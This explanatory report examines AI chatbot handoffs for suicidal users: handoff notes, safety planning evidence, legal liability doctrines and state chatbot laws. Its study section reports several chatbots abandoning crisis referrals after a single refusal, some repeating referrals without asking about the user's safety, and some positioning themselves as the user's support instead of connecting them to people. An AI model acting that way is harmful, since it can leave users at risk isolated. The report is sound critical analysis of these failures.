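No trial has tested this sequence. The closest may be the one described in *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*, the protocol for a randomised trial that compares contact from a professional with a list of resources.

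### What the human needs to know

A counsellor who has been told nothing about the conversation has to ask the user to repeat the worst parts of it. Hospitals have a similar problem when doctors change shifts, and many use a format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2014 that medical errors and preventable harm to patients fell after children's hospitals adopted it. They compared the hospitals before and after the change instead of randomising them, and staff also had training, so the format may not account for all of the improvement.

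The note below is invented. Maya, 29, has agreed to a text chat with a crisis counsellor. She will let the chatbot send a summary but not the transcript, and she does not want anyone to contact her sister.

| Part of I-PASS | Note to the counsellor |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | High, by the chatbot's estimate. No clinician has assessed her. At 11:25 p.m. she wrote that she might not get through tonight. |
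| Patient summary | Suicidal thoughts for three weeks, worse since she lost her job on Monday. Has a method in mind and says it is in her flat. Says she has not acted on it. Alone. Earlier attempts: not asked. |
| Action list | Assess her risk again. Agree on how to put distance between her and the method. Decide together who she will speak to tomorrow. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Refused a phone call because she fears the police. Has agreed to one text message if the chat drops. Has not shared her address. Does not want her sister contacted. Has left some things out of this note. |
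| Synthesis by the receiver | Tell Maya the main points and ask what is wrong or missing. |

In a real note, the summary would name the method, because the counsellor needs to know it to help her move it out of reach. The summary would also distinguish "not asked" from "no". If a language model wrote "no earlier attempts" when nobody had asked about them, it would falsely reassure the counsellor, and a counsellor with other people waiting might not check.

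Maya had also written at length about her sister's divorce, but the chatbot leaves this out of the note because the counsellor doesn't need it. The decision would be harder if Maya had been drinking and asked the chatbot not to mention it, because drinking affects her risk tonight. The chatbot would respect her choice but state that the note is incomplete, so the counsellor knows to ask.

When one doctor hands a patient over to another, the receiving doctor repeats the main points to the colleague who is leaving. When a chatbot hands over to a human professional, it makes more sense for the professional to repeat them to Maya, who knows better than the chatbot whether they are right.

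How much a note should contain also depends on who receives it. A friend who gets a Trusted Contact notice learns only the general reason for it, and has less need than a counsellor to know about a method or an earlier attempt. If a company contacts someone without the user's agreement, it should send only what that person needs to find the user and keep them safe.

### While the human is on the way

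Transfers can fail while the user is waiting in a queue. Almost 18% of NHS 111 callers in 2022 hung up before anyone answered, and the average wait for a text reply from 988 has exceeded 12 minutes in some months. A chatbot that says goodbye as soon as it has requested a counsellor may leave the user alone for that long.

Most advice about these minutes rests on expert opinion. Clinical guidelines and gatekeeper training support asking whether the user is safe right now and whether anyone is with them. The chatbot should also give honest updates about the wait. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 87.6% of participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations very or extremely important, the highest share for any quality. Openness about the limits of privacy came second. If the chatbot says a conversation is confidential when a reviewer or counsellor will read it, the user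 could lose trust in the chatbot just as the human arrives.

Encouraging the user to put distance between themselves and anything they might use to attempt suicide has somewhat better support, because it is part of safety plans that have reduced suicide attempts in trials. But those trials tested the whole plan, and human staff delivered it.

### What chatbots do after a refusal

Many users will refuse the transfer. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to accept help, a pattern psychologists call help negation, so a refusal is not a sign that the user is safe.

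*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations. Each began with a simulated user expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or an intent to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user refused, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

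All the chatbots recommended help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how they responded when the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help at the first refusal, continuing after an average of 0.01 of the ten refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued after 9.94. The table shows five of the chatbots.

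| | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Replies after a refusal that asked about barriers | Recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 82.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 34.0% |
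| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

Gemini and Grok kept repeating the referral but seldom asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time but dropped the referral, then usually returned to it once the subject had changed. Chatbots that gave up on the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, whereas a gatekeeper is supposed to connect the person to other people.

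Of the chatbots' 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. Severity made less difference than it should have. Chatbots continued through an average of 4.27 refusals when the user had stated an intent to act and 3.01 when the user had expressed only a passive wish to be dead.

Nepal and colleagues compared older and newer versions of five chatbots, and the newer version stopped making referrals sooner in every pair. The two OpenAI pairs changed most, with the average falling by about half. The older versions in both Claude pairs were already near zero. The study cannot show why, but developers may have overcorrected when training newer models not to insert crisis numbers where users found them unhelpful.

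Persistence is an imperfect measure of good conduct. The count ended at the first reply with no referral, so a chatbot that asked "What worries you about calling?" without repeating the number would have scored as giving up. This probably had little effect, because even the chatbot that asked about barriers most often did so in only 12.2% of its replies after a refusal. The count could also overstate persistence, because a passing remark that 988 is always there counted as a recommendation.

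The simulated user also refused in the same words every time and never explained why, whereas real people soften, give reasons or change their minds. The researchers used the models through a developer interface with no added instructions, so the companies' own apps may behave differently.

### What to do after a refusal

*Safety Planning*, an article on patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, describes how doctors used to ask patients to sign or verbally agree to a "no-suicide contract", promising not to attempt suicide. There is no evidence that these contracts work. They can make patients feel coerced, and a patient who has promised may hide suicidal thoughts so as not to disappoint the doctor. A chatbot should avoid pressing for the same promise, because the user could learn to hide the truth from it.

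Clinicians now tend to write a safety plan with the patient instead. The plan lists, in the patient's own words, warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to make the surroundings safer. Unlike a referral, it can help someone who refuses to talk to anyone tonight.

Most of the evidence concerns plans combined with follow-up phone calls. Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, randomised 800 people in two US jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to. One group wrote a plan with a clinician, who then tried to phone them at least four times after their release. Both groups had monitoring and emergency referral. Over the following year, the 655 people who were released had these results:

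| Per person per year | Safety plan and calls | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts, preparations and related hospital stays | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| Suicide attempts | 1.06 | 2.35 |

The plan and calls reduced the first rate by 42% and the second by 55%. Nearly the same number of people in each group had at least one such event, so the benefit came mainly from fewer repeat attempts among people who made many. The clinicians averaged only 2.4 calls per person.

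The group with plans did not use significantly more mental health treatment than the other group, which suggests that a plan and a few calls can protect people who never take up the referral. A company that judged handoffs only by how many users reached a professional would miss that benefit.

Studies in emergency departments suggest the same. In a trial with nearly 1,400 suicidal patients at eight hospitals, screening, safety planning and periodic calls led to 30% fewer suicide attempts than standard care, according to Brown University (2017). Another study, described by NEJM Journal Watch, compared 1,186 patients who received a safety plan and calls at five veterans' hospitals with 454 who received usual care at four others. Over six months, suicidal behaviour was about half as common among patients who received the plan and calls, and their odds of attending at least one mental health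 appointment were twice as high. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls this a randomised trial, but the hospitals were not assigned at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

The average effect across trials is smaller. Homan and colleagues combined 23 trials of brief interventions for adults who had attempted suicide, including therapy sessions, letters and calls, and found that the odds of another attempt were 28% lower. Six trials measured whether people went on to use mental health services. Their combined result favoured the interventions but was too uncertain to rule out a reduction in service use.

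In the jail and emergency department studies, staff made the plans and the calls. A chatbot could help a user draft a plan, but this may not prevent as many attempts. The user might value the call mostly because a particular person remembered them.

The steps a chatbot could take after a refusal therefore have very different support:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write a safety plan and arrange for a human to call | Controlled trials, with human staff |
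| Ask what makes contact difficult, and answer truthfully | One trial with more reported use of services, one with no effect on clicks |
| Offer help with contacting a friend or relative | Survey association only |
| Ask about immediate safety | Expert opinion |
| Return to the offer later in the conversation | Untested |

Contacting a friend deserves more attention than its place in the table suggests. In the survey, 62.4% did not want to burden anyone, but only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted, which means many had someone they trusted but did not want to burden. Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot help the user choose a safe person, write a short message and ask whether that person is free to talk. The chatbot should not promise that the friend will react well, or assume that a relative is safe to tell.

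### How hard to press

One refusal is weak evidence of what a person will do. In the Koko trial, some users said they were not very likely to use a crisis service. Of those who answered the follow-up, 43.3% reported using one within hours. Dropping the subject after one refusal would mean giving up on many people who might have changed their minds.

Repeating the same referral can also do harm. Most participants in the survey had received generic or repetitive replies from a chatbot, and those who received them more often reported worse outcomes, though people in worse states may notice such replies more. About one in six participants (16.3%) said AI was their only support, and 70% of this group had thought about suicide in the past year. If repeated referrals lead one of them to leave the conversation, they may have no other support.

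A referral might itself do harm. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* reports that people who used online tests that recommended in-person care were more likely than users of other tests to search later for ways to end their lives. The tests that recommended in-person care may have attracted people who were already more unwell, so the finding is a reason to study the question but doesn't justify stopping referrals.

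Deciding whether to offer a transfer again after a refusal involves a trade-off like the one behind an escalation threshold. Suppose one more offer leads a share *a* of users to accept help and a share *b* to leave. If accepting brings a benefit V and leaving causes a loss L, the offer is worth making when *a*V > *b*L.

Suppose V is five times L, and a second offer persuades eight users in 100 and drives away ten. The net gain is 30 units (8 × 5 − 10). If the fifth identical offer persuades only one user and drives away ten, the net loss is five units. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a chatbot, and Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be.

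The formula suggests changing the offer instead of repeating it, since people who refused the last offer can be persuaded by a new one. After a refusal, the chatbot could ask what made the call unappealing, then suggest text instead of voice, or a friend instead of a stranger. If the user still declines and is not in immediate danger, it could stop asking but keep checking on their safety and working on a plan. It should raise the handoff again if the user's situation worsens or before the conversation ends.

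For a user who intends to act tonight, V is much larger, and the chatbot should accept a greater risk of annoying them. It can tell the user directly that it is asking again because of what they wrote about tonight. If the user still refuses, the company has to decide whether to involve someone without their agreement, and it should not present that decision as another offer.

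## Whether a human in the chain takes over the maker's legal responsibility

A person who receives a crisis case may misjudge it, act too late or do nothing. If the user then dies, the company that made the chatbot could argue that the recipient, not the company, is legally responsible. US drug makers can make a similar argument under the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets the maker of a prescription product meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber instead of the patient. But the reasons for the doctrine apply to few of the people who receive crisis cases.

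### What the doctrine covers

US manufacturers generally have to warn users about their products' dangers. Courts made an exception for prescription drugs, and the phrase "learned intermediary" appears to come from a federal appeals court decision, the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966). Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, a survey by a law firm that defends manufacturers, quotes a 2022 ruling that every state has adopted the doctrine in some form.

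The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the rule. The Restatement is an influential summary of the law, but it binds courts only where they adopt it. Section 6(d) requires the maker of a prescription drug or device to give reasonable warnings to health care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. If the maker knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position, it must warn the patient.

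The doctrine assumes that the doctor has the training to understand the product's risks, knows the patient's needs, receives an adequate warning from the maker and decides independently what to recommend. Justice Groban (2024) explained for the California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* that a doctor combines the maker's warnings with medical training and knowledge of the particular patient. In a 1989 case in Reed Smith's survey, the Delaware Supreme Court said that patients expect the doctor's independent judgement and cannot get the product without a doctor's order.

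If the maker warns the doctor properly and the doctor fails to tell the patient, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker. If the maker's warning was inadequate, the patient can still sue the maker. Groban stressed that the doctrine does not make manufacturers immune.

The doctrine also applies only to failures to warn. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, the family could claim that the chatbot's design was defective, and the doctrine would not be a defense to that claim.

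A warning in this legal sense describes a danger of the product, such as a drug's side effect, so an alert about a user does not qualify. The equivalent for a crisis system would be a statement that it misses some crises, works less reliably in long conversations or sometimes sends alerts late. A company could send a therapist an accurate alert about one patient without disclosing these limits, and the therapist might then assume after a week without alerts that the patient was safe.

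### When the maker has to warn the patient directly

Courts have made exceptions where no doctor really stood between the maker and the patient. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. The maker, Wyeth, had put a warning on an insert in each bottle of 100 doses, but neither Davis nor the pharmacist read it.

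In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Judge Merrill (1968) held for a federal appeals court that Wyeth owed the consumer a warning about its polio vaccine, because the choice to take it called for real judgement, either by the patient or by a doctor on his behalf. He rejected Wyeth's argument that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to require a warning. Health officials had predicted that about 0.9 in every million adults would catch polio naturally in 1962, the year before Davis took the vaccine, so the court considered the vaccine about as risky for him as going without it.

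New Jersey's highest court made another exception, for products that companies advertise to patients. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors and nurses implant under the skin, in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*. Women who sued over its side effects said the advertisements praised its convenience and mentioned no dangers. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*, Justice O'Hern (1999) wrote for a five-to-two majority that a company that markets a drug directly to consumers can be liable to them if its advertising lacks an adequate warning. Courts presume that a company has met its duty to warn if it followed federal rules on warnings, but a plaintiff can challenge that presumption.

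O'Hern also held that a doctor's involvement does not necessarily break the chain of causation between the maker's conduct and the injury. A jury can find both the maker and the doctor at fault and divide responsibility between them.

Two lower New Jersey courts had refused to make this exception in the same case, and the two dissenting justices thought state legislation ruled it out. Courts elsewhere have also declined to adopt it, including the Texas Supreme Court in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). Whether a chatbot company loses the doctrine's protection by advertising to the public could therefore depend on the state.

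O'Hern noted that the doctrine partly assumes manufacturers cannot communicate with patients. This argument applies to chatbots whether or not the company advertises, because the company communicates with its users all the time and could tell them about the limits of its crisis detection at almost no cost.

### When a warning would not have changed the doctor's mind

A patient must prove both that the maker gave the doctor an inadequate warning and that the inadequate warning caused the injury. *Himes* concerned a machine for electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression by passing a current through the head to cause a seizure. Michelle Himes had the treatment 26 times. She said she was warned only about short-term memory loss, and that the machine's maker, Somatics, had not told her doctor about the risk of permanent brain damage and severe permanent amnesia.

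Himes's doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning, so a federal trial court ruled for Somatics. The appeals court then asked California's Supreme Court whether state law required Himes to show that such a warning would have changed her doctor's decision.

All seven justices agreed that it did not. A patient can instead show that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor still recommended it. The patient's own claim in hindsight is not enough. Groban cautioned that other states may have different requirements, and the court did not decide what happens when a doctor never reads the maker's warnings.

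The same reasoning could matter in a crisis handoff. Suppose a clinic gives its patients a chatbot that alerts their therapists to crises, and the maker does not disclose that it misses one crisis in ten. A therapist testifies that she would have used it even if she had known. A patient's family might still win against the maker if the therapist would have told the patient about the missed crises and a prudent patient would then have declined to rely on the chatbot.

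### What scholars argue about AI

*Sterling*, *Davis*, *Perez* and *Himes* concerned drugs, a vaccine and a medical device. How the courts' reasoning applies to AI is mostly unsettled, and scholars and lawyers still argue about it.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026), a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, distinguishes two situations. In the first, AI assists a clinician, for example by flagging a dangerous drug combination in a patient's record. The clinician decides what to do before any advice reaches the patient, so the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect the developer from claims that it failed to warn the patient. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient directly, with no clinician in between, so the doctrine does not protect the developer.

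Earlier cases firmly support the second conclusion, since courts have consistently held that a manufacturer owes its duty to the patient when there is no intermediary. However, this does not mean that the developer is liable. Etkin and Joralemon say it remains unsettled whether strict product liability, negligence or another theory would apply. One federal trial court has allowed a design claim to treat a chatbot as a product, but the parties settled before an appeal court could review that decision.

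Other scholars doubt that the doctrine should protect developers, even when a clinician is involved. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) points out that the doctrine assumes the doctor is well placed to judge the product's risks. But a busy clinician may be less able than the developer to notice when a language model invents plausible evidence. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts that rely too heavily on doctors' expertise and on federal regulation of medical devices may deny injured patients fair compensation.

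*A New Intermediary* (2025), from the law firm Winston & Strawn, asks whether the learned intermediary doctrine could extend to an AI system that replaces the doctor between a drug maker and a patient. It argues that the doctrine depends on superior knowledge, which AI may have. But the doctrine also leaves the patient a doctor to sue, and a patient cannot sue a chatbot. The duty would have to fall on the chatbot's developer, whose liability is still unsettled.

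### Four people who might receive the case

The table compares the doctrine's four assumptions with four people who might receive a crisis case. Courts do not appear to have applied the doctrine to any of these handoffs, so the comparison is only an analogy.

| | Treating clinician | Crisis-line counsellor | Named friend | Company's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the expertise | Yes | Trained in crisis support, often not in medicine | No | Some training |
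| Knows the user | Yes, including medical history | Only from the conversation | Often well, but perhaps not this side of them | Only from the chat |
| Has an adequate warning about the system | Possible, if the maker provides it | Usually not | Unlikely | Only what the employer provides |
| Decides independently | Yes | Yes, under the crisis line's policies | Yes, but with no professional duty | No, the company sets the rules |

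The order of events also matters. A prescriber can refuse to prescribe a drug before the patient gets it. In most crisis handoffs, the human arrives after the chatbot has been talking to the user, perhaps for months, and cannot undo what the chatbot has said.

#### The treating clinician

The analogy works best when a clinic chooses a chatbot and gives it to its patients. As with a drug, the clinician is involved before the patient uses the chatbot and can decide that it is unsuitable for that patient. The maker can tell the clinic how often the system misses crises, how long alerts take and which patients it has not been tested on. The clinician can explain those limits to the patient and owes the patient a professional duty of care.

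Even then, section 6(d) could require the maker to warn patients directly. If the maker knows that nobody at the clinic reads alerts at night, it has reason to know that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk during those hours. The same may be true if its system sends so many false alarms that clinicians have stopped reading them.

The analogy is much weaker if the patient started using a general-purpose chatbot without telling the clinician. An alert would then bring the clinician into an existing relationship between the patient and the company. The clinician might become responsible for how they responded to the alert, but would have had no chance to judge whether the patient should start using the chatbot.

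#### The crisis-line counsellor

An intermediary does not have to be a doctor. In *Saray Perez & et als vs Wyeth Laboratories, & et als*, an earlier ruling in the Norplant case, a New Jersey appeals court treated a nurse as an intermediary because the law allowed her to prescribe and insert the implant. New Jersey's highest court later reversed the judgment because of the advertising. A counsellor's lack of a medical degree would therefore not rule out treating them as an intermediary. But unlike the nurse, who controlled access to the implant and discussed it with a patient, a counsellor does not control access to a chatbot and may not know its limits.

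If a company only refers a user to a counsellor and the user never calls, the company can hardly claim that the counsellor took over its duty. A warm transfer gives the company a better argument, because the counsellor takes charge of the conversation and can be responsible for what happens next.

If the chatbot's summary wrongly rules out earlier suicide attempts and the counsellor therefore underestimates the danger, both the summary and the counsellor's judgement may have contributed to the harm. The reasoning in *Perez* would let a jury consider both.

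#### The named friend

A friend may know the user better than any professional does, but has no training and usually no legal duty to rescue the user. In *Davis*, even a pharmacist's involvement did not relieve the vaccine maker of its duty. If the law moved a company's duty to a friend, an injured user might have nobody to sue.

Because OpenAI's Trusted Contact notices lack detail, it is harder to argue that the friend knew enough to take over responsibility. The friend would also need to know that the system can miss a crisis, so that they don't assume the user is well when no notice arrives.

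#### The company's own reviewer

The doctrine moves a duty from the maker to someone outside the company. A reviewer who works for the maker is part of the company, so warning that reviewer about the system's limits would amount to the company warning itself. The company also chooses the reviewer's training, workload and criteria, and decides how much of the conversation the reviewer sees.

US employers are also generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a reviewer negligently closes a case and the law recognises a duty to the user, the company is therefore likely to be held responsible for the mistake. Using an outside contractor might complicate a claim, but courts consider how much control the company has over the work, and a company can also be negligent in choosing or supervising the people it relies on.

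Human review may weaken the company's legal position. If software flags a conversation and nobody reads it, the company can argue that it did not know about the danger. That argument is much harder to make once an employee has read the conversation. This is a poor reason to avoid human review, since reviewers can prevent deaths, but it shows that a company does not pass on its responsibility by employing them.

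### The clinician's liability for following or overriding AI

A clinician who accepts alerts from a chatbot takes on legal risks of their own. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026, *Medical Law Review*) examines these risks under English law. English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis. Following official guidance is strong evidence of reasonable care, and a doctor who departs from it is expected to explain why.

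Berz concludes that doctors have no general duty to follow AI, even if it is more accurate than the average doctor. Such a system may not be more accurate than a particular doctor treating a particular patient. She argues that a duty could arise only if the system is lawful to use for the purpose, a guideline body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the clinician can understand in medical terms why it made its recommendation. Even then, the clinician could override the recommendation for good reasons.

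Following AI can also be negligent. Berz gives the example of a doctor who stops investigating because a diagnostic tool fails to flag a brain tumour. Relying on an endorsed tool would normally be reasonable, but perhaps not if other evidence contradicted the result or the tool had never been validated for similar patients. When a patient's life is at stake and the system gives no intelligible reason for its output, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further. Berz considers it especially risky to rely on tools that mainly speed up work, such as those that sort cases into a queue.

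A suicide risk score would have difficulty meeting her conditions in England, where NICE tells staff not to use such scores to decide who gets treatment. A clinician who refused to see a patient because a chatbot rated the risk as low would have trouble defending that decision.

If an alert quotes a patient who says she has a plan for tonight, however, the clinician has direct evidence of danger and not only a chatbot's rating. The limited duty to follow AI would not excuse ignoring that evidence. With the patient's agreement, a maker could send her words so that the clinician does not have to rely on an unexplained score.

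Berz advises clinicians to record both the system's output and how they interpreted it. English courts can draw conclusions against a party that failed to keep evidence it had a duty to keep. In one case, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because there was no duty to keep it. If a clinic loses its chatbot alerts, whether the loss counts against it could likewise depend on whether it had a duty to keep them.

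#### The position in the United States

US malpractice law requires doctors to give standard care, meaning the care expected of a competent doctor in the same specialty. A doctor who does so will usually not be liable, even if an AI system correctly recommended something else, but one who departs from standard care on an AI system's advice and harms the patient will probably be liable. Doctors are therefore legally safest using AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, although following AI advice could eventually become standard care.

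Jurors may be more forgiving than the law suggests. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 people to judge hypothetical cases as jurors might. Participants usually thought doctors who followed an AI system's unusual advice should not be liable, even when the patient was injured. They were less certain about doctors who rejected such advice.

In focus groups reported by Medical Economics (2025), 18 US and European surgeons generally accepted that they remained responsible when they used AI, though some wanted to share responsibility if they had followed its instructions properly. Stanford HAI, a research institute, notes that AI tools with a human in the loop may make hospitals and clinicians more likely to face liability. Price (2026) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that clinicians are poorly prepared to supervise these systems, so giving them final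 responsibility does not reflect how medicine actually works.

If clinicians take on this liability without enough time or information, they may refuse to accept alerts from chatbots. They may also respond to every alert with the most cautious step, such as sending police to a patient who does not need them.

Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may also come to require doctors to ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about medication. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US physicians in which 29% had never had a patient tell them about using AI, while 30% believed that most patients used it.

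Their argument concerns prescribing, but a therapist could ask a similar question about suicidal thoughts. Sophie Rottenberg's therapist did not know what she was telling ChatGPT. Rottenberg might not have answered truthfully, but the question is easy to ask and does not depend on an alert.

### Outside the United States

The learned intermediary doctrine is mainly a US rule. *Beyond Automation* (2026) calls it a useful analogy for other countries but not a solution they can simply adopt. The paper argues that courts should assess product defects, organisational failures and professional negligence separately.

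*Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) found that in both the United States and the European Union, manufacturers are generally liable for defective products and health care providers for their own fault. Both systems can leave an injured person without compensation when an AI system works as designed, its maker has followed the safety rules and nobody can explain the harmful output. The paper found that this gap could also affect consumers who use a general-purpose chatbot without a doctor.

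The European Commission proposed two directives to deal with such problems. It later withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault. The revised Product Liability Directive became law and prevents companies from using contract terms to exclude their liability. It also treats software and AI as products even when a company supplies them as a service, according to Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith. In the United States, AI companies still argue in court that chatbots are services, to which strict product liability generally does not apply.

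EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured user would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But the directive does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability to the injured person because someone else's act or omission also contributed. If a defective alert system and a careless clinician together caused a death, the maker could seek a contribution from the clinician, but it could not pay the family less because of the clinician's mistake.

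## Assigning each duty before something goes wrong

An AI company cannot usually pass its responsibility to the friend, counsellor or reviewer who receives a case, so it needs to know its own duties. In the United States, state laws on companion chatbots now specify a few of them. Negligence law may add more, but courts have only begun to decide how it applies to chatbots.

### What the new laws require

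The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) forbids companies from running a companion chatbot without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a dialogue on personal matters |
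| Required response to a user in crisis | Refer the user to a crisis service | Make reasonable efforts to detect the crisis, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Publicity | Protocol on the company's website, and annual reports to the state from July 2027 | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone a violation injures | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Up to $15,000 a day |

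Both laws name only one specific step, a referral. A company could probably comply without employing any reviewers or finding out whether anybody called the crisis line, although courts might eventually interpret New York's "reasonable efforts" to require more. California's annual reports will include the number of referral notices a company issued, but not how many users in crisis never saw one, which was the problem Ramaswamy and colleagues found with the banner in ChatGPT Health. Neither law requires a company's protocol to cover threats to other people.

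The definitions are also open to dispute. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot might claim this exemption. California exempts only bots used solely for such purposes, which is harder to claim for ChatGPT. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported for NPR that technology companies are trying to word state rules to exclude some of their key products.

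Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Several also cover violence to others, eating disorders or severe emotional crises.

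Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further and require an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the company must use clinical best practices to decide how its AI provides "additional intervention". As Tobey and colleagues describe it, that intervention comes from the AI, so a company might satisfy the rule with better replies, without ever involving a human.

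More chatbot rules are coming. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year and also covers proposals in Congress. In September, California's governor signed a set of child safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). New York banned certain chatbot behaviour towards children in October, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

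China's internet regulator proposed a much stricter rule in draft measures in December 2025. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a human would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The California and New York laws do not mention a human takeover.

### The therapist's duty to protect others

US law generally does not require anyone to control another person's behaviour or warn a possible victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

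In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but her parents later alleged that the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

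The court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also applies if the therapist should have reached that conclusion by the standards of the profession. It rests on a "special relationship", here between therapist and patient. The campus police had also learned of the threat, but the court found that they had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff and therefore no duty to warn her.

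An AI company resembles the therapist in some ways. It may be the only party that learns of the threat, and the user may have confided in its chatbot over many months. The possible victim has no way to find out about the danger. Some companies already employ people to assess threats and refer them to the police, so requiring companies to do this carefully would not add a new kind of work.

However, a therapist accepts each patient and examines them in person, while a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users and no employee reads most of their conversations. No profession has yet set standards for when a company "should have" recognised a threat. Very few users are planning violence, so a company that feared a lawsuit over each one it missed would probably report many harmless people to the police.

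Justice Clark raised a similar objection in his dissent in *Tarasoff*, predicting that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would commit too many people to hospital. Some evidence supports the broader worry that the duty can backfire. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by about 5%. However, the states differed in other ways, and the study did not observe what patients told their therapists.

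*Tarasoff* protects third parties, so suicide is a separate matter. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend the duty to warning parents that their adult daughter might kill herself. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The court did not want to discourage people from offering informal counselling. A chatbot company could compare itself to the pastors, though its product is commercial and they were volunteering to help a member of their congregation.

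Justice Mosk suggested a narrower duty in *Tarasoff*, which would apply only when the therapist had actually predicted violence. An AI company's equivalent duty would begin once a reviewer had read a conversation and judged the threat serious. This would avoid blaming the company for every undetected threat, but it would also give the company a reason not to review conversations.

### The duty that comes from offering to help

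Someone with no duty to help can take one on by starting to help. Under section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who undertakes to protect another must use reasonable care. The helper is liable if their carelessness increases the risk of harm, or if the other person is harmed because of relying on the help.

The US Supreme Court applied this idea to a lighthouse in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard did not have to run the lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it had gone out.

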